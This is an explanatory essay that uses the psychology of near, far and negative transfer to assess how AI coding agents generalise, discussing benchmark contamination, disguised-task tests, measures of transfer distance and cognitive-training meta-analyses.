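# Near and far transfer as a framework for judging generalisation in AI agents

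## What transfer of learning means

Transfer of learning is the effect that learning one task has on learning or performing another. Psychologists have measured it for more than a century, largely because pupils need to use what they learn in school elsewhere. Transfer now matters for AI agents too, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. An agent's score on one set of tasks is useful mainly as a guide to how it will do on others.

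In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a bug to fix in Django, an open-source Python framework for building websites. Django generates a method that displays a field's value, and it was replacing any such method the programmer had already written. The agent searched the code for the method's name, opened the file that came up and saw that Django installed its version unconditionally. It added a check for an existing method, finishing in 37 actions. Chen and colleagues then replaced the project's own names with plausible substitutes, so that the folder "db/models" became "storage_engine/object_models", and made other cosmetic changes that left the program's behaviour the same. This time the agent listed directories, read source files and tests, set up a small reproduction of the bug, and submitted the same repair after 217 actions.

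The agent still repaired the bug correctly after the names were changed, but this doesn't show whether it worked out the repair or recalled it. Django's code and past repairs are public, so the model inside the agent may have seen this repair in training, and the renamed code may still resemble Django enough for the model to match it. The sixfold rise in actions suggests that the familiar names had helped the agent find the right file quickly.

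### Near, far and negative transfer

Any claim about transfer involves a source task, on which the learning took place, and a target task, on which its effect is measured. Near transfer is transfer to a task that shares most of its features with the source task, as when a mechanic repairs a new car engine built much like earlier ones. Far transfer is transfer to a task that shares few of those features, as when a chess player who has learned to control the centre of the board applies the idea to politics. Earlier learning can also make performance on a new task worse, as when someone speaks a foreign language in the word order of their native one. This is called negative transfer.

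The examples come from Perkins and Salomon's encyclopedia article *Transfer of Learning* (1992), which cautions that near and far are "intuitive notions that resist precise codification", though psychologists have since split the distance into nine dimensions. The article found it unclear, for example, whether transfer between two versions of the same puzzle is near or far. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves rings of different sizes among three pegs. In the other version, three extraterrestrial monsters pass crystal globes to one another under logically equivalent rules. The puzzles share an underlying structure, meaning the relations and rules that determine which solution works, but differ in their surface features, meaning the wording, names, formats and settings that can change without changing the solution. People who have solved one version usually fail to notice its connection with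 the other, although they can use it once somebody points it out.

The renamed Django project is a disguised puzzle of the same kind, and solving either one does not by itself show transfer. Someone who solves the monster version may have solved it from scratch, without using anything they learned from the ring version. Transfer is an effect of earlier training, so showing it requires a comparison, ideally between learners who had that training and learners who did not.

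### Formal discipline and identical elements

Around 1900 many educators believed in formal discipline. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes this as the doctrine that studying Latin and other difficult subjects develops general skills of learning and attention, much as exercise develops a muscle. The skills should then help with everything else.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested transfer on a very small scale. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s, until they had improved considerably. Before and after the practice, they also marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A among 500 capitals. If the practice had strengthened a general power of observation, all these results should have improved about as much as the practised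 one, but they did not. Accuracy improved most for words with s and p and for words with e and r, on pages laid out like the practice pages. Each of those pairs shares a letter with the practised pair. Eight other people, who took three of the tests twice with no practice in between, got a little faster and missed more words.

Thorndike's explanation, the theory of identical elements, was that practice carries over only as far as the two tasks share specific components, such as spotting the letter s or moving the eyes along a column of a certain width. The evidence was modest. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough, and each of the many variants they added had a single subject. But later studies have mostly supported them. Perkins and Salomon report that Thorndike went on to compare students who had taken Latin with students who had not, and found no advantage in other school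 subjects.

An experiment that the psychologist Charles Judd described in 1908 is harder to explain with the theory of identical elements. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under 12 inches of water. One group also heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that shifts the target's apparent position. Both groups did equally well at that depth. When the target was under only 4 inches of water, the children who had heard the explanation did much better, according to the National Research Council. The theory can explain this if a principle counts as an element, and Perkins and Salomon allow that it does. But the theory then predicts less, because almost any two tasks have some principle in common, and only the result shows whether the learner used it.

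The first half of the experiment is as instructive as the second for anyone who tests AI agents, because scores on the practised task did not show which children understood refraction and which had only trained a throw. Max Wertheimer, another psychologist, saw the same thing in geometry lessons. Pupils who had memorised a procedure for the area of a parallelogram did as well on ordinary parallelograms as pupils who had seen how to rearrange the figure into a rectangle. When given unfamiliar figures, the pupils who had memorised the procedure answered, "We haven't had that yet."

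### The engineer's "transfer learning"

Machine-learning engineers use a similar phrase, "transfer learning", for something else. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) defines it formally. A domain is a space of possible inputs together with their probability distribution, $\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$. A task is a set of possible labels together with the function that assigns them, $\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f\}$. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and task to improve $f$ on the target. For instance, an engineer who has a program that recognises cars in photographs can build on it to recognise trucks, and will need fewer labelled photographs of trucks.

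Transfer learning is a method that engineers choose to apply, while transfer of learning is an effect, which may be positive, negative or nil. The fields are related. Zhuang and colleagues trace the engineers' idea back to Judd, and both fields use the term "negative transfer". Nearly every language model is a product of transfer learning, because its developers train it on general text and adapt it afterwards. This does not imply that an agent's skill at repairing Django will carry over to a hospital's billing software, but mixing up the two terms leads to that inference.

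### How developers train and test agents

In pretraining, a model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous, general collection of writing and code. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, to reduce its errors. Supervised fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of tasks paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains increasingly to such techniques after pretraining, and to extra computation when the model is used. A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, the text it receives with a request. This learning doesn't change the weights and lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

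The tasks a model trains on can all be source tasks. If a model has repaired thousands of bugs during reinforcement learning, repairing another is near transfer, however difficult it looks to a person.

A model on its own only produces output such as text. The scaffold, or agent harness, is the software that carries out the model's requests to use tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can have a large effect on the score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a case in which changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 23% to 33.2%.

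Those figures are pass rates on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a set way of grading them. SWE-bench Verified, the source of the Django bug, has 500 tasks taken from twelve open-source projects. The agent receives a report of the problem and the code from before a human fixed it. To pass, its change must satisfy tests that the old code failed without breaking tests that the old code passed. The agent sees neither set of tests. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, usually at the first attempt. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, OpenAI recorded that leading models' pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which repaired or retired 480 of those tasks, the leading systems now solve almost all the remaining tasks.

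Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, makes such numbers hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens it to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. The company had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task texts word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task given only the task's ID. In another Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem report does not explicitly ask for and which a model could not reliably infer from the report alone. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning referred to the Django version that introduced the parameter.

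### Recognition or reasoning

That solution rested at least partly on recognition, which means finding a response by matching the situation to stored patterns. Flexible reasoning means working out a response from the rules and facts of the situation, including by searching ahead. Perkins and Salomon drew a similar distinction for people. On what they called the low road, familiar cues trigger practised responses, as when a car driver drives a rented truck. The high road involves deliberate abstraction and a search for connections. Expert chess players depend heavily on recognition, so relying on it is not a sign of weakness. But a large enough store of patterns can produce the same answers as reasoning on any fixed set of tasks. The answers differ when no stored pattern fits or the best match is wrong, so designing a test to distinguish the two requires knowing roughly which patterns are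 stored.

Thorndike and Woodworth knew what their subjects had practised because they had assigned it. Outsiders who test a commercial language model rarely know as much about its training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually on how much they disclose, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 points out of 100 in a year, and that companies were least open about their training data and computing power. Transfer distance is how much the target task differs from the source task, so nobody can properly state it without knowing the source task.

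Researchers therefore look for traces of memory in the answers. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures how much of an agent's code also occurs in the original program. It cuts both into overlapping runs of 12 tokens, the small units of code that a program counts, and computes

$$\frac{|G_{12} \cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|},$$

where $G_{12}$ holds the runs from the generated code and $R_{12}$ those from the reference. The strongest signal of memorisation came from three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. In *SWE Atlas* (2026) the successful solutions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to refactoring tasks, which ask for a reorganisation of existing code, had little in common with the reference solutions. Low overlap rules out copying and not much else. A model that has retained which file was at fault, and what sort of check it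 lacked, can write the repair in fresh code. Nor does it help to block the internet during the test. The locked protocol of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* prevents agents from looking up solutions, but cannot undo memorisation during training.

Altering the task gives better evidence of whether a model relies on familiarity. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the code, the pass rates of three models fell by 6.0 to 7.4 percentage points. The renamed code might simply have been harder to work with, so they also gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems more recent than the model, in both plain and fully disguised form. It solved 19 (17.27%) in each form, which suggests that the disguise lowers performance by removing familiarity. However, the full disguise had reduced the same model's successes on older tasks by about a quarter, and a similar reduction here would be only about five problems, which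 chance could hide.

Most of the pass rate remained after the renaming. Flexible reasoning would explain this, but so would stored knowledge of how the repairs work, which renaming does not remove. The renamed bug also needed the same repair as before, whereas Judd's shallower water required a different throw.

Brand and Denain note that most software engineers work on closed-source code that models will not be familiar with. An agent's value to these engineers depends on how much of its success on altered tasks comes from recognition, how much comes from flexible reasoning, and how far from its training each still works.

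## How the distance between two tasks is measured

Psychologists have no agreed way to decide whether a target task is near to or far from the trained task. In the n-back task, a common exercise in memory training, a person watches a series of items and says whether each one matches the item n places earlier. Suppose people practise it for a month and then do better on a broad test of working memory, the ability to hold and update information for a short time. The review *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* would class this as far transfer. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, would class it as "less near" transfer, because both tasks exercise memory. The review's author knew of no official method for settling such cases.

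### Nine dimensions

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of research had failed to settle whether far transfer occurs because researchers meant different things by "far". One might use it for a new subject and another for a long delay, so comparing their results meant comparing "apples and oranges". They proposed placing every study on nine dimensions. Three concern content, or what transfers, and six concern context, or when and where it transfers.

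The content dimensions are the learned skill, the performance change and the memory demands. The learned skill can be a specific procedure, such as long division, or a general principle. The performance change is the kind of improvement the researcher looks for, which may be faster work, more accurate work or a better choice of approach. Memory demands are how much the learner must do without prompting. A pupil may only have to carry out a method the teacher has named, or may have to remember without a cue that a useful method exists. People who solve the monster puzzle only after somebody points out its similarity to the Tower of Hanoi face the lightest memory demands.

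*Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training for older adults, summarises the predictions that accompany these dimensions: transfer is most likely when people apply a general principle to a specific task, when the training and the test have similar requirements, and when the test places little demand on memory.

The context dimensions start with knowledge domain, which is the subject matter. Botany is close to biology, for example, while art is far from science. Physical context is the place, and temporal context is the time between learning and test. Functional context is the activity's purpose, such as passing an exam or filling in a tax form. Social context is whether the person works alone or with others. Modality is the form the task takes, so a written test is nearer to a lecture than a wood carving is.

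Barnett and Ceci concluded that it was "misguided" to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, meaning one figure for how much better trained people do than untrained people. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but nobody had tested the conditions that mattered for many of the main questions.

Gobet and Sala disagree, and think near and far transfer are fairly easy to tell apart in most cases. For example, going from 2-back to 3-back is near, and going from 2-back to an IQ test is far. They also think researchers should test whether different kinds of training have different effects, instead of assuming that they do. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can compare the spread in the results with the spread that chance alone would produce. For far transfer from cognitive training, Gobet and Sala found essentially no spread beyond chance,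 so an average summarises those results fairly. An average would be misleading for a coding agent whose training raised its pass rate by 20 percentage points in one new programming language and by nothing in another, because the average gain of 10 points doesn't match the gain in either language.

### Shared rules

Thorndike never said exactly what an identical element was, and the nine dimensions do not fill that gap. In 1985 the psychologists Kevin Singley and John Anderson proposed the production rule as the element, and they developed the idea in a 1989 book. A production rule pairs conditions with actions, such as "if this correction is finished and the page shows another, then look up the next one." Transfer should depend on how many of the target task's rules the learner already has.

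They tested this on text editors, in an experiment that *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) describes. People who had never used an editor spent three hours a day for six days making the corrections marked on printed pages. Two of the editors, ED and EDT, displayed one line at a time and took typed commands, such as "s/is/was/p" to change "is" to "was" in the current line. The third, Emacs, showed a page of text and a movable cursor. One group used Emacs throughout. The others began with one or both of the line editors and moved to Emacs for the last two days. People who switched from one line editor to the other on the third day were much faster than beginners. By the fourth day they had caught up with people who had used that editor all along.

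Singley and Anderson wrote out a set of rules for each editor and calculated the overlap, giving more weight to rules that people use more often. In symbols, the idea is roughly

$$\text{predicted transfer} = \frac{\sum_{r \in S \cap T} f(r)}{\sum_{r \in T} f(r)},$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the sets of rules for the source and target tasks, and $f(r)$ is how often the target task uses rule $r$. The editors shared most of the rules for planning a correction but not the rules for particular keystrokes. The line editors also had more in common with each other than with Emacs. For the move from a line editor to Emacs, the overlap predicted 33% transfer. The actual figure was 62%.

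The prediction came from an analysis of the tasks, so it could be tested against the results, which showed it was wrong. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) had more success with a separate rule-based model, which predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in whether the verb or the noun came first in a command.

Taatgen explains the shortfall by proposing that the shared elements are smaller than rules. Each is a step that compares or moves a single piece of information, whatever its content. Counting from 2 to 5 and working out that a canary is an animal both involve moving along a chain until the end point is reached, so practice at counting supplies part of the routine for the other task. This version fits the editor results better, but it brings back the difficulty with Judd's principle of refraction, because if the elements are small enough, almost any two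 tasks share some. Taatgen reduces this problem by fixing the set of elements in advance and by requiring the model to reproduce the course of learning as well as the transfer.

Skill at using a rule can depend on the direction in which it was practised, which a list of the facts two tasks share would miss. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite an experiment in which some people practised working out what code in the programming language LISP would produce, and others practised writing LISP code to produce a given result. Each group was much better in the direction it had practised, although a later study found some transfer between the two. By the same reasoning, a test of how well a coding agent repairs code may be a poor guide to how well it reviews code.

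Nobody can yet list the rules that a large language model uses. A person can analyse the task instead, but must assume that the model approaches it the same way. Some agents, however, store skills as readable notes that they retrieve during later tasks. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) compared notes on whole tasks with notes on parts of tasks by counting how many later groups of tasks each note was retrieved in. The partial notes had the higher average on each of three benchmarks (2.4 against 2.1, 3.4 against 2.9, and 3.2 against 1.4). Taatgen's theory would suggest this result, but retrieval alone doesn't show that a note helped.

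### Savings and the transfer effectiveness ratio

Knowing the distance between two tasks still leaves the question of how much transfer took place. Air forces wanted a number, because flying hours are expensive and they hoped to replace some of them with hours in a simulator. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, gives two formulas. Let $C$ be the practice that an untrained control group needs on the target task to reach a set standard, $E$ the practice that the trained group needs to reach the same standard, and $X$ the practice that the trained group had on the source task. Then

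$$\text{savings} = \frac{C - E}{C}, \qquad \text{transfer effectiveness ratio} = \frac{C - E}{X}.$$

Suppose student pilots normally need 20 hours in the aircraft, but only 15 after 10 hours in a simulator. The savings are (20 − 15)/20, or 25%. The transfer effectiveness ratio is (20 − 15)/10, or 0.5, so each simulator hour replaced half an hour of flying. The simulator therefore saves money only if an hour in it costs less than half as much as an hour in the aircraft. If saving the same five flying hours had taken 100 simulator hours, the savings would still be 25%, but the ratio would be 0.05. Both measures are negative when students need more flying hours after simulator training than without it.

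Hours are a poor unit for measuring an agent's practice, because they depend on the hardware and on how many copies run at once. Practice could instead be measured in attempts at the task, weight updates, computing power or money, but these measures can give different results. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two ways while they worked through a series of tasks. Reinforcement learning used 32 attempts and eight weight updates per task. Self-distillation, in which the model learned to imitate a copy of itself that had also seen a successful attempt or some feedback, used 48 attempts and three updates. Reinforcement learning therefore used less practice when measured in attempts, but more when measured in updates.

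*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also counts human decisions as part of the effort of adapting. If an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions to suit the new task, the agent did not adapt by itself. A fair comparison would state $C$, $E$ and $X$ in the same unit, and preferably repeat the calculation in a second unit. AI testers can start the control and trained groups as identical copies of the same model, an advantage the air force did not have.

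Most benchmarks record only the score on a first attempt, which shows where learning on the target task starts, whereas savings depend on how long it takes to reach a standard. For example, two agents might each solve 40% of problems in an unfamiliar programming language at first, but one might reach 60% after 50 practice attempts and the other after 500. Their first-attempt scores would not reveal this large difference in savings. In *Rethinking transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz (1999) argued for "dynamic (rather than static)" assessment of people. In the editor experiment, too, a test on the third day alone would have shown a slight disadvantage from switching between line editors, but that disadvantage had disappeared a day later.

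A first-attempt score can still show transfer if it is compared with a baseline. Mirtaheri and colleagues scored their agent on each task before it could learn from that task, then compared its scores with those of the same model when it kept nothing from earlier tasks. Average success across four environments was 28.8% without memory and 49.4% with the best method of keeping earlier attempts in the prompt. The difference shows transfer from earlier tasks to later ones, but it doesn't measure how much practice the agent saved.

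Expressing such a gain as a percentage of the starting score also makes the result depend on where the scale starts. In one of Payne's examples, simulator training raises the average grade from 8.75 to 10.50 on a scale of 1 to 12, which is 20% transfer. If the scale ran from 0 to 11, the same flying performance would give 23%. Pass rates have a true zero, but a gain of five percentage points is still a 100% improvement on a starting rate of 5% and only about a 6% improvement on a starting rate of 80%.

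### A coding agent on the nine dimensions

Suppose developers have trained an agent by reinforcement learning to repair bugs in Python projects. It works alone, through a command line, and automatic tests grade its repairs. The table compares four other jobs with that training.

| Dimension | Python bug, files renamed | Bug in another language, Rust | Budget spreadsheet with wrong totals | Price negotiation with a supplier |
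|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | The whole repair procedure | Reproducing, locating and testing, but not the details of Python | The principle of tracing an error to its source | At most a habit such as checking facts first |
| Performance change | More repairs, fewer actions | More repairs | More errors found, in a better order | A better approach and better terms |
| Memory demands | Recognise a familiar kind of bug | Recognise which steps still apply | Recall unprompted that debugging is relevant | Recall unprompted that anything is relevant |
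| Knowledge domain | Same | Neighbouring | Accounting | Commerce |
| Physical context | Unclear; same tools | Unclear; mostly the same tools | Unclear; spreadsheet program | Unclear; email |
| Temporal context | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Functional context | Graded repair | Graded repair | Office work for a client | A deal between two parties |
| Social context | Alone | Alone | Alone | With a counterpart |
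| Modality | Code | Code | Grid of numbers and formulas | Conversation |

The time between training and testing has no clear meaning for a model, because its weights stay the same until somebody changes them. A person who learned to repair bugs a year ago will have forgotten some of it, but a year in storage does nothing to a model. During that year, the developers may train the model further, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others. New versions of Rust may also come out. A tester should record each of these changes separately instead of the number of months.

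An agent that keeps its experience in the prompt forgets as it works on more tasks, not as days pass. In one setting, Mirtaheri and colleagues had new attempts replace the oldest ones once the allotted space was full. By the last of 22 repair tasks in one software project, the prompt held attempts from an average of only 6.4 of the 21 earlier tasks.

Physical context is hardly clearer, since the agent is not in a room. The nearest equivalent is its scaffold and tools, but moving from a command line to a spreadsheet program also changes the modality, so one change would count on two dimensions. Functional context keeps some meaning, because a tester can present the same repair as an exam question or as a paying customer's request. It is hard to say how far apart those are for a model, or what would correspond to the difference between schoolwork and play. The social dimension is easier to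 apply, because a negotiation involves another party whether a person or an AI is negotiating.

### Profiles, learners and circular definitions

The nine entries in a column do not add up to a single distance. Most people would agree that the Rust bug is farther from the agent's training than the renamed Python project, because it is at least as far on every row and farther on some. A Python bug that the agent has to fix by talking a customer through it on the telephone is harder to place. Its knowledge domain is nearer than the Rust bug's, but its modality and social context are farther. Barnett and Ceci do not say how to weigh a new programming language against a telephone call. Any single scale has to choose a weighting, including the five levels of the Generalization Spectrum, a framework for studying how far training gains travel in language models.

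The weight each kind of difference between two tasks should get may also vary from learner to learner. Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, taught 178 people a rule of probability using a problem about guessing answers on a test, then gave them new problems on similar topics or distant ones, such as the existence of aliens. Prior knowledge predicted success only on problems whose structural features differed from the first problem's. Nearly 11% of participants could not solve the original problem even after studying it. Counting them would have made their failure on the new problems look like a failure to transfer, when they had learned nothing that could transfer.

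The distance between two tasks also depends on how much the learner has already practised. Taatgen describes an experiment in which adults practised simple additions and got slightly faster, but improved little at adding multi-column numbers. This is probably because they were already so good at simple addition that more practice taught them nothing general. Children might have gained much more from the same exercise.

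A language model's prior knowledge also comes from pretraining, which the table leaves out. The negotiation may be far from the agent's training in bug repair but close to bargaining advice in the model's pretraining data, so an outsider who sees the agent negotiate well cannot tell how far any skill transferred.

A researcher has to measure the distance between two tasks using something other than the transfer result. If they call a spreadsheet task "far" because the agent failed at it, the claim that agents fail at far transfer becomes true by definition, and no experiment can disprove it.

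One possible measure is how strongly abilities correlate. von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change*, discuss a proposal based on a model of intelligence with 69 narrow abilities, grouped into eight broad ones under general intelligence. Transfer within a narrow ability would be nearest, within a broad ability intermediate, and between broad abilities far. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* applied a simple version of this. The study trained people to remember names with faces, and classed recall of names with occupations as near transfer because scores on it correlated more strongly with name-face recall than scores on the other tests did.

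The proposal is at least testable, but the evidence so far is against it. Some recent studies of working-memory training found no transfer even between strongly correlated tasks. Two abilities can be correlated because they share a biological basis, even if practising one does not improve the other.

### Defining similarity by transfer

In 2024 a small group of AI safety researchers defined the similarity of two tasks by how much training on one improved performance on the other. They used two older OpenAI models, Babbage and the larger Davinci, and eight tasks, five in mathematics and three in multiple-choice text. For each pair of tasks, they fine-tuned a model on 200 examples of task A and then 10 of task B. They compared its score on B with that of a model fine-tuned only on the 10 examples of B.

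The tasks fell into three sensible groups: mathematics, trivia and translation. But the results do not behave like distances, which are the same in both directions. Training on addition helped with subtraction much more than training on subtraction helped with addition. In Davinci, training on mathematical expressions helped with subtraction but not the other way round, while Babbage showed no such difference. A task should also be closest to itself, but after training on questions about faith, Babbage improved more at science questions than at questions about faith.

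The researchers saw less transfer in Davinci, the larger model, and suggested that generalisation grows more slowly with a model's size than specific skills do. That doesn't follow if Davinci was already good at the target tasks and had less room to improve. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. A table of measured transfer can still be useful for choosing training data, but it can't explain why one task helps with another, because "similar" in such a table only means that one task helps with the other.

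*Donors and Recipients* (2025) avoids this circularity by taking its distances from linguistics. It fine-tuned models on a task in one of 11 languages and tested them on the same task in another. The more two languages differed in syntax, the less the training transferred (rank correlation −0.605, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Differences in how the languages sound mattered much less (−0.206), as one would expect of models that work with text. Because the distances were measured independently of transfer, either correlation could have been zero. A tester could do something similar for the coding agent by scoring how much each programming language's grammar and standard library differ from Python's before running the agent on any of them.

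## What training studies on people found

Psychologists measure the distance between tasks in different ways, but they agree that improving on an intelligence test after practising a memory task is far transfer. In 2008 a team led by Susanne Jaeggi reported that people who practised a working-memory task had improved on Raven's Matrices, a test in which the solver chooses the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Raven's is a standard measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), this experiment popularised the idea that practice in one domain can raise a general ability, which then helps in many others. Researchers have now run hundreds of experiments on cognitive training, which includes music lessons, chess and video games as well as memory drills.

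### The standard design

To test whether a month of n-back practice raises fluid intelligence, researchers decide who trains, ideally at random. They would learn little from comparing people who already do such exercises with people who don't, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. Chess players, for example, score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, which is about 7 or 8 points on most IQ scales. Sala and Gobet think it more likely that cleverer people take up chess and do well at it than that chess makes people cleverer.

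Everyone then takes a pretest. With 20 people per group, one group can start ahead by chance even after random assignment, so researchers use the pretest to compare gains instead of final scores. The pretest should include a test close to the training, such as another memory task, and a distant one, such as Raven's. The near test shows whether people learned anything that could transfer.

One group now trains for a month while a passive control group carries on with normal life. Both groups then retake the tests. People tend to do better on a test the second time, because they know the format and have found ways to tackle the questions. The passive group shows how large that improvement is without training. Thorndike and Woodworth's eight unpractised subjects served the same purpose in 1901.

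The effect of the training is the difference between the two gains, in standard deviations:

$$g \approx \frac{(\text{post}_T - \text{pre}_T) - (\text{post}_C - \text{pre}_C)}{SD_{\text{pre}}}$$

Here $T$ is the trained group and $C$ is the control group, and researchers usually add a small correction for sample size. If the trained group goes from 20 puzzles solved to 24, the control group goes from 20 to 23, and the standard deviation is 5, the effect is (4 − 3)/5, or 0.2. Without the control group, the researchers would have estimated the effect at 0.8.

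### What an active control group adds

Members of a passive control group do nothing for a month while the trained group works at a demanding programme. The trained people probably hope that the programme will help, and they may try harder at the second test. An improvement that comes from such expectations is a placebo effect. To rule it out, researchers use an active control group, which gets equal training of another kind. For memory training, Gobet and Sala suggest visual search, in which people look for a target among other items and the task gets harder as they improve. Visual search is demanding, and people believe that it works, but it does not train working memory.

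The choice of control group can change the results a great deal. In Sala and Gobet's meta-analyses of studies on children, music lessons improved other abilities by an average of 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive controls, but by only 0.03 compared with active controls. Working-memory training improved other abilities by 0.18 and 0.05 respectively, but its effect on other memory tasks was nearly the same with either control group (0.46 and 0.44).

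Many training studies still have no active control group. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* examined 19 studies of healthy older adults, ten of which lacked one. Nine of those ten reported a positive result.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. A laboratory in Padua ran more than ten studies of one memory programme for older adults, and nearly all of them found medium to large effects, even on tests of far transfer. The control participants often filled in biographical questionnaires instead of training. Gobet and Sala report that another study, which compared the same programme with demanding visual-search training, found small near transfer and no far transfer.

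Even a demanding control activity may not lead participants to expect as much improvement as the training does. *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* points out that the control activity has to match the training in everything except the critical ingredient, including what participants expect from it. Researchers can check expectations by asking participants, but only four of the 19 studies of older adults did.

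Au and colleagues argued in 2020 that the type of control group makes no meaningful difference. If so, placebo effects can't explain why the far-transfer figures shrink. Gobet and Sala reply that this analysis counted some studies more than once and mixed far transfer with near transfer. They too find little placebo effect in near transfer. They also accept that placebo effects don't occur everywhere, and found none in video-game training.

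### From 0.12 to zero

Most of these experiments are too small to be conclusive on their own. A typical one has about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 per group. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a second-order meta-analysis, pooling 14 meta-analyses with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. Four measured near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks. The other ten measured far transfer to abilities such as reasoning and language from memory training, video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine mental games with exercise.

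They also corrected for publication bias. Journals prefer positive findings, so a small study is more likely to appear in print if it happens to find a large effect. To estimate how much this inflates the average, a statistician can fit a line through the published results,

$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, SE_i,$$

where $SE_i$ is the standard error of study $i$, a measure of its imprecision. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the effect that a perfectly precise study should find. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with and without this kind of correction.

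| | All studies | All studies, corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Active controls only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.12 is a little under two IQ points, and either adjustment alone reduces it by two thirds. Near transfer shrinks but remains after both adjustments. It was largest in typically developing children, at 0.49 after both, compared with 0.14 in adults.

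The final estimate of zero depends partly on a judgement about which correction to use. When the line gave no clear sign of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally took the closest to zero of several estimates, which pulls the average toward zero. Pooling all 134 samples that had active controls, with no correction, is less debatable and gives an average effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07). Even the top of that range is only about one IQ point, and publication bias would tend to make the figure too high.

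All these tests took place immediately after training, so the data can't show whether a benefit appears later, as it did for people who switched between text editors.

### Do some programmes work better than others?

In 2019 Green and colleagues, a group of 48 cognitive-training researchers, objected to treating "brain training" as one category. They argued that each intervention differs from the others in some way and will therefore have its own pattern of effects. On this view, some programmes could work even if the average effect is zero. The researchers also said that results are hard to compare because the field lacks common methods.

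Gobet and Sala want researchers to test for such differences before explaining them. They use an example from a statistics textbook to show how easily chance can look like a pattern. A computer generated the results of 30 studies at random from a population in which the correlation between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer was 0.33. It also assigned the organisations' characteristics, including size, at random. The correlations in the 30 studies ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. By chance, the correlation was statistically significant in 83% of the studies from large organisations but in only 50% of those from small ones.

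The test for real differences subtracts the variance that chance should produce:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{true}} = \sigma^2_{\text{observed}} - \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}},$$

with any negative answer counted as zero. Before any adjustment, the ten far-transfer averages ran from 0.04 for video games in older adults to 0.19 for music. Their variance was 0.00129, and sampling error alone should have produced about 0.00235. The estimate of the true variance is therefore zero, which means that the programmes differed no more than they would if all of them had the same effect. Somebody who chose music lessons because 0.19 was the highest figure would have no good reason for the choice. For near transfer the observed variance was 0.01116 and chance accounted for only 0.00281. About three quarters of that spread was real, and Sala and colleagues attribute it to differences in how fast children and adults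 learn.

The estimate of zero true variance doesn't prove that all the programmes are equally effective. Sampling error alone would give the ten averages a standard deviation of about 0.05, so true differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily go undetected. Only three of the chess studies had an active control group. After both adjustments, the averages are suspiciously close, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 where chance should produce more than 0.05. Choosing the estimate nearest to zero probably pushed them together.

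Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, pooled 50 studies of a single commercial memory programme and still found far-transfer effects consistently near zero. Gobet and Sala point out that if training helped some people while the average effect stayed at zero, it would have to make others worse, and there is no obvious reason why n-back practice should damage anyone's reasoning.

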